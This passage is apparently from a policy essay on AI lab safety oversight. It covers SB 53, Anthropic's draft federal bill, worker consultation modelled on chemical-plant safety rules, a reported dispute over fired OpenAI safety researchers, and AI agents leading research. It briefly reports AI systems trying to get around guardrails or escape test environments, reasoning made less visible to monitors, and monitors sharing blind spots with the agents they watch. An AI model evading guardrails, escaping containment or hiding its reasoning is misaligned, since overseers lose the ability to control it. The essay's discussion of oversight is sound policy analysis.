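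Other proposals focus on oversight from outside the company. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the largest developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, much faster than SB 53's monthly update. The summary mentions no duty to consult staff. On November 18, 2026, California published its own recommendations for further legislation, which included safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

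Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, would rather rely on pressure from staff than wait for a law. He thinks loud objections from employees, journalists and experts have achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because companies fear losing the people they need. He asked Anthropic's staff to oppose parts of the company's draft bill. But informal pressure works only if staff find out about decisions in time, and Wiblin complained that Anthropic had promoted the draft privately, which made it hard for insiders to object.

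### Without an agreed definition of an AI hazard

AI has nothing as settled as the chemical rules' lists of substances. The definitions that decide which companies SB 53 covers are provisional, and California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update them. The PSM standard also requires an employer to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure before a hazard team starts work, and no lab could write the equivalent for a model's behaviour. The Indian Express reports Robinson's warning that AI capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to make AI act in line with human goals.

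This objection is partly right. A hazard study of a model can't be as complete as one of a distillation column, and requiring that by law would mostly produce paperwork. But a participation duty can be triggered by a decision or a document, which is easy to define. It could apply to any test, review or safeguard that the developer's own framework calls for. The engineer in the invented case could see that a check was missing without a theory of AI risk. The aviation rule also has no precise definition of a hazard, and lets the company decide which of its employees' concerns qualify.

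This approach rewards a lab for writing a vague framework, so a law would have to set a minimum list of reviews. That list could start with containment and security, because those are the parts of a lab most like an industrial plant.

### Secrets and security

AI lab executives fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Transformer considers that fear justified. A leak could do more harm than in the chemical industry, because a criminal might use a stolen AI model to attack people, whereas a competitor with a stolen catalyst recipe costs a company money.

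OpenAI fired three safety researchers on October 1, 2026, in a dispute that shows how badly things can go without agreement on what staff may tell outsiders. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company began looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its model Astra. OpenAI suspected Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni of passing details of its models to an outside researcher, and its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. All three deny breaking any rules.

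Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

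OpenAI says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It also says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it does not dismiss people for that. Wiblin thought the reasons given to the three were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the question.

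SB 53 would not have protected a conversation with METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of the company. The PSM standard is a better model because it gives full access to trade secrets in return for a confidentiality agreement. A lab could adopt this approach for a named list of outside evaluators. Staff would know whom they could talk to, and the company could still punish anyone who went beyond the list. If the company punished someone, a rule requiring written reasons would make the decision easier to challenge.

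Some information should probably still be restricted. Very few people need the details that would help someone steal a model, and a representative can check that a security review took place without reading it.

### Too many reports, or the wrong ones

A lab with thousands of opinionated staff might receive a very large number of reports, many of them trivial. Staff would have plenty to report. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* says that OpenAI and other AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, including attempts by AI to get around its guardrails or escape its test environment.

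NASA's analysts screen thousands of aviation safety reports a month, so a large volume is manageable. Minor reports are also useful together, since several vague complaints about one test environment may show that it leaks. Monthly personal updates on every minor report would be a burden, so a lab could answer routine reports once and keep the updates for serious ones.

Reports driven by factional disputes are a harder problem. Staff disagree about whether labs should train more powerful models at all, and someone who wants training to stop has a reason to report every imperfection. A company would suspect this of its critics even when it wasn't true. The best protection is to require the committee to judge the report and ignore the motive. For example, whether the security team checked the containment doesn't depend on who filed the report. Reports that rest on a prediction, such as "this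 model will help terrorists", are more easily shaped by factional views, and an outsider on the committee would be most useful there.

A stop-work right is easier to misuse than a reporting channel, because using it halts work immediately. That is another reason to limit it to cases where a check is missing, at least until a lab has seen how people use it.

### Money and careers

Most of OpenAI's staff are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a cause, and Transformer notes that dismissed staff could lose large future payouts. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but it does not address the more ordinary pressure on employees whose shares rise in value with each successful launch.

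Consultation helps with this more than a hotline does. A worker who answers a question that the company had to put to everyone on the team is doing her job, so she doesn't single herself out as she would by volunteering a warning, and colleagues who share her doubts are likely to say so at the same time. BP's staff survey and its hotline showed the same difference.

A worker participation duty would not remove the bias that comes with owning shares, though a committee that includes someone without shares would correct for it a little. Labs could also keep the launch date from affecting the pay of people who approve releases, much as BP could have kept process safety in its bonus formula.

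### When consultation becomes a signature

A lab could send its evaluators a 200-page risk assessment at six in the evening, ask for comments by morning, and get everyone's signature. Robinson's experience suggests that such rushed consultation is a real danger. He was closer to the launches than almost any employee and still left, complaining that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". Tom's Hardware reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but had found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

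A rule can't make managers care what workers say, but it could set a minimum number of working days between the draft assessment and the decision so that workers have time to respond. It could also require a written answer to each objection and a record of the consultation, like the summary in a British offshore platform's safety case.

Publishing each dissent would probably backfire, because a company would press its staff to withdraw objections that might embarrass it at a launch. The state could instead collect this information confidentially. Under SB 53, large developers already send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use, and the state could ask them to add how many people they consulted, how long those people had and what they objected to. If a developer reported one day of consultation and no objections for every model, officials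 would have reason to suspect that the consultation was a formality.

### No inspectorate to enforce the duty

OSHA, the FAA and Europe's national authorities can send inspectors. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives documents and the attorney general can go to court, but SB 53 does not create inspectors who could enter a lab and interview its evaluators. Without them, a company could ignore a duty to consult workers and nobody outside would notice.

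The existing inspectorates are weaker than they look, as OSHA's record at Texas City showed. Staff are in the building every day, so their participation partly makes up for limited inspection, provided they have someone to call. A small office that answered calls from staff representatives and could demand documents would cost far less than a full inspectorate. It would need technical people, who are hard to hire because labs pay so much more than governments.

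Anthropic's draft bill would provide evaluators but give the government little power to act on their warnings. According to Wiblin, the Commerce Secretary would have to sign off personally on a case against a model and persuade a federal court in Washington, D.C. that the danger was imminent. An order to stop training would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general go to the same court. This would also help staff, who could take warnings the Commerce Department ignored to a state attorney general.

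### When AI agents do the research

All of these replies assume that people see what happens at a lab, and that assumption is getting weaker. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is approximate, but a change of that size in six months is hard to dismiss as measurement error.

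Worker participation depends on what the people doing the work notice. An engineer who sets up an experiment herself notices that the test environment has an open connection, but if she supervises agents that set it up, she may see only a summary showing that the experiment finished. In the invented case, one agent might have restarted the run on Friday night and another written the log. The engineer could then find the open connection only if the log was accurate and she had a reason to look.

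Where AI agents lead work at a lab, access to information would matter more than a reporting channel, since people can't report what they never see. Staff and their representatives would need to read the agents' own records, and the lab would need to name a person responsible for each piece of work an agent leads. Otherwise the duty to consult "the people who know the process" might apply to nobody.

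The records also have to be readable. Korbak wrote that he had spent months warning that labs were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, one of the best tools for catching misbehaviour. The Free Press Journal reports that Astra is said to use a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI says it agrees that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping frontier models open to monitoring, and that it continues to invest in research on the problem. Operators at Texas City got used to a liquid level that their gauge couldn't show. A lab whose staff can no longer follow its agents' reasoning has a similar problem with its instruments, and a hazard team would be right to ask about it before the run begins.

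Labs could have monitoring software file reports in the same system staff use, much as airlines compare flight data with crew reports. That would catch events no person saw. But the software may come from the same family of models as the agents it monitors and could miss the same problems, so people would still need to read a sample of the original records.
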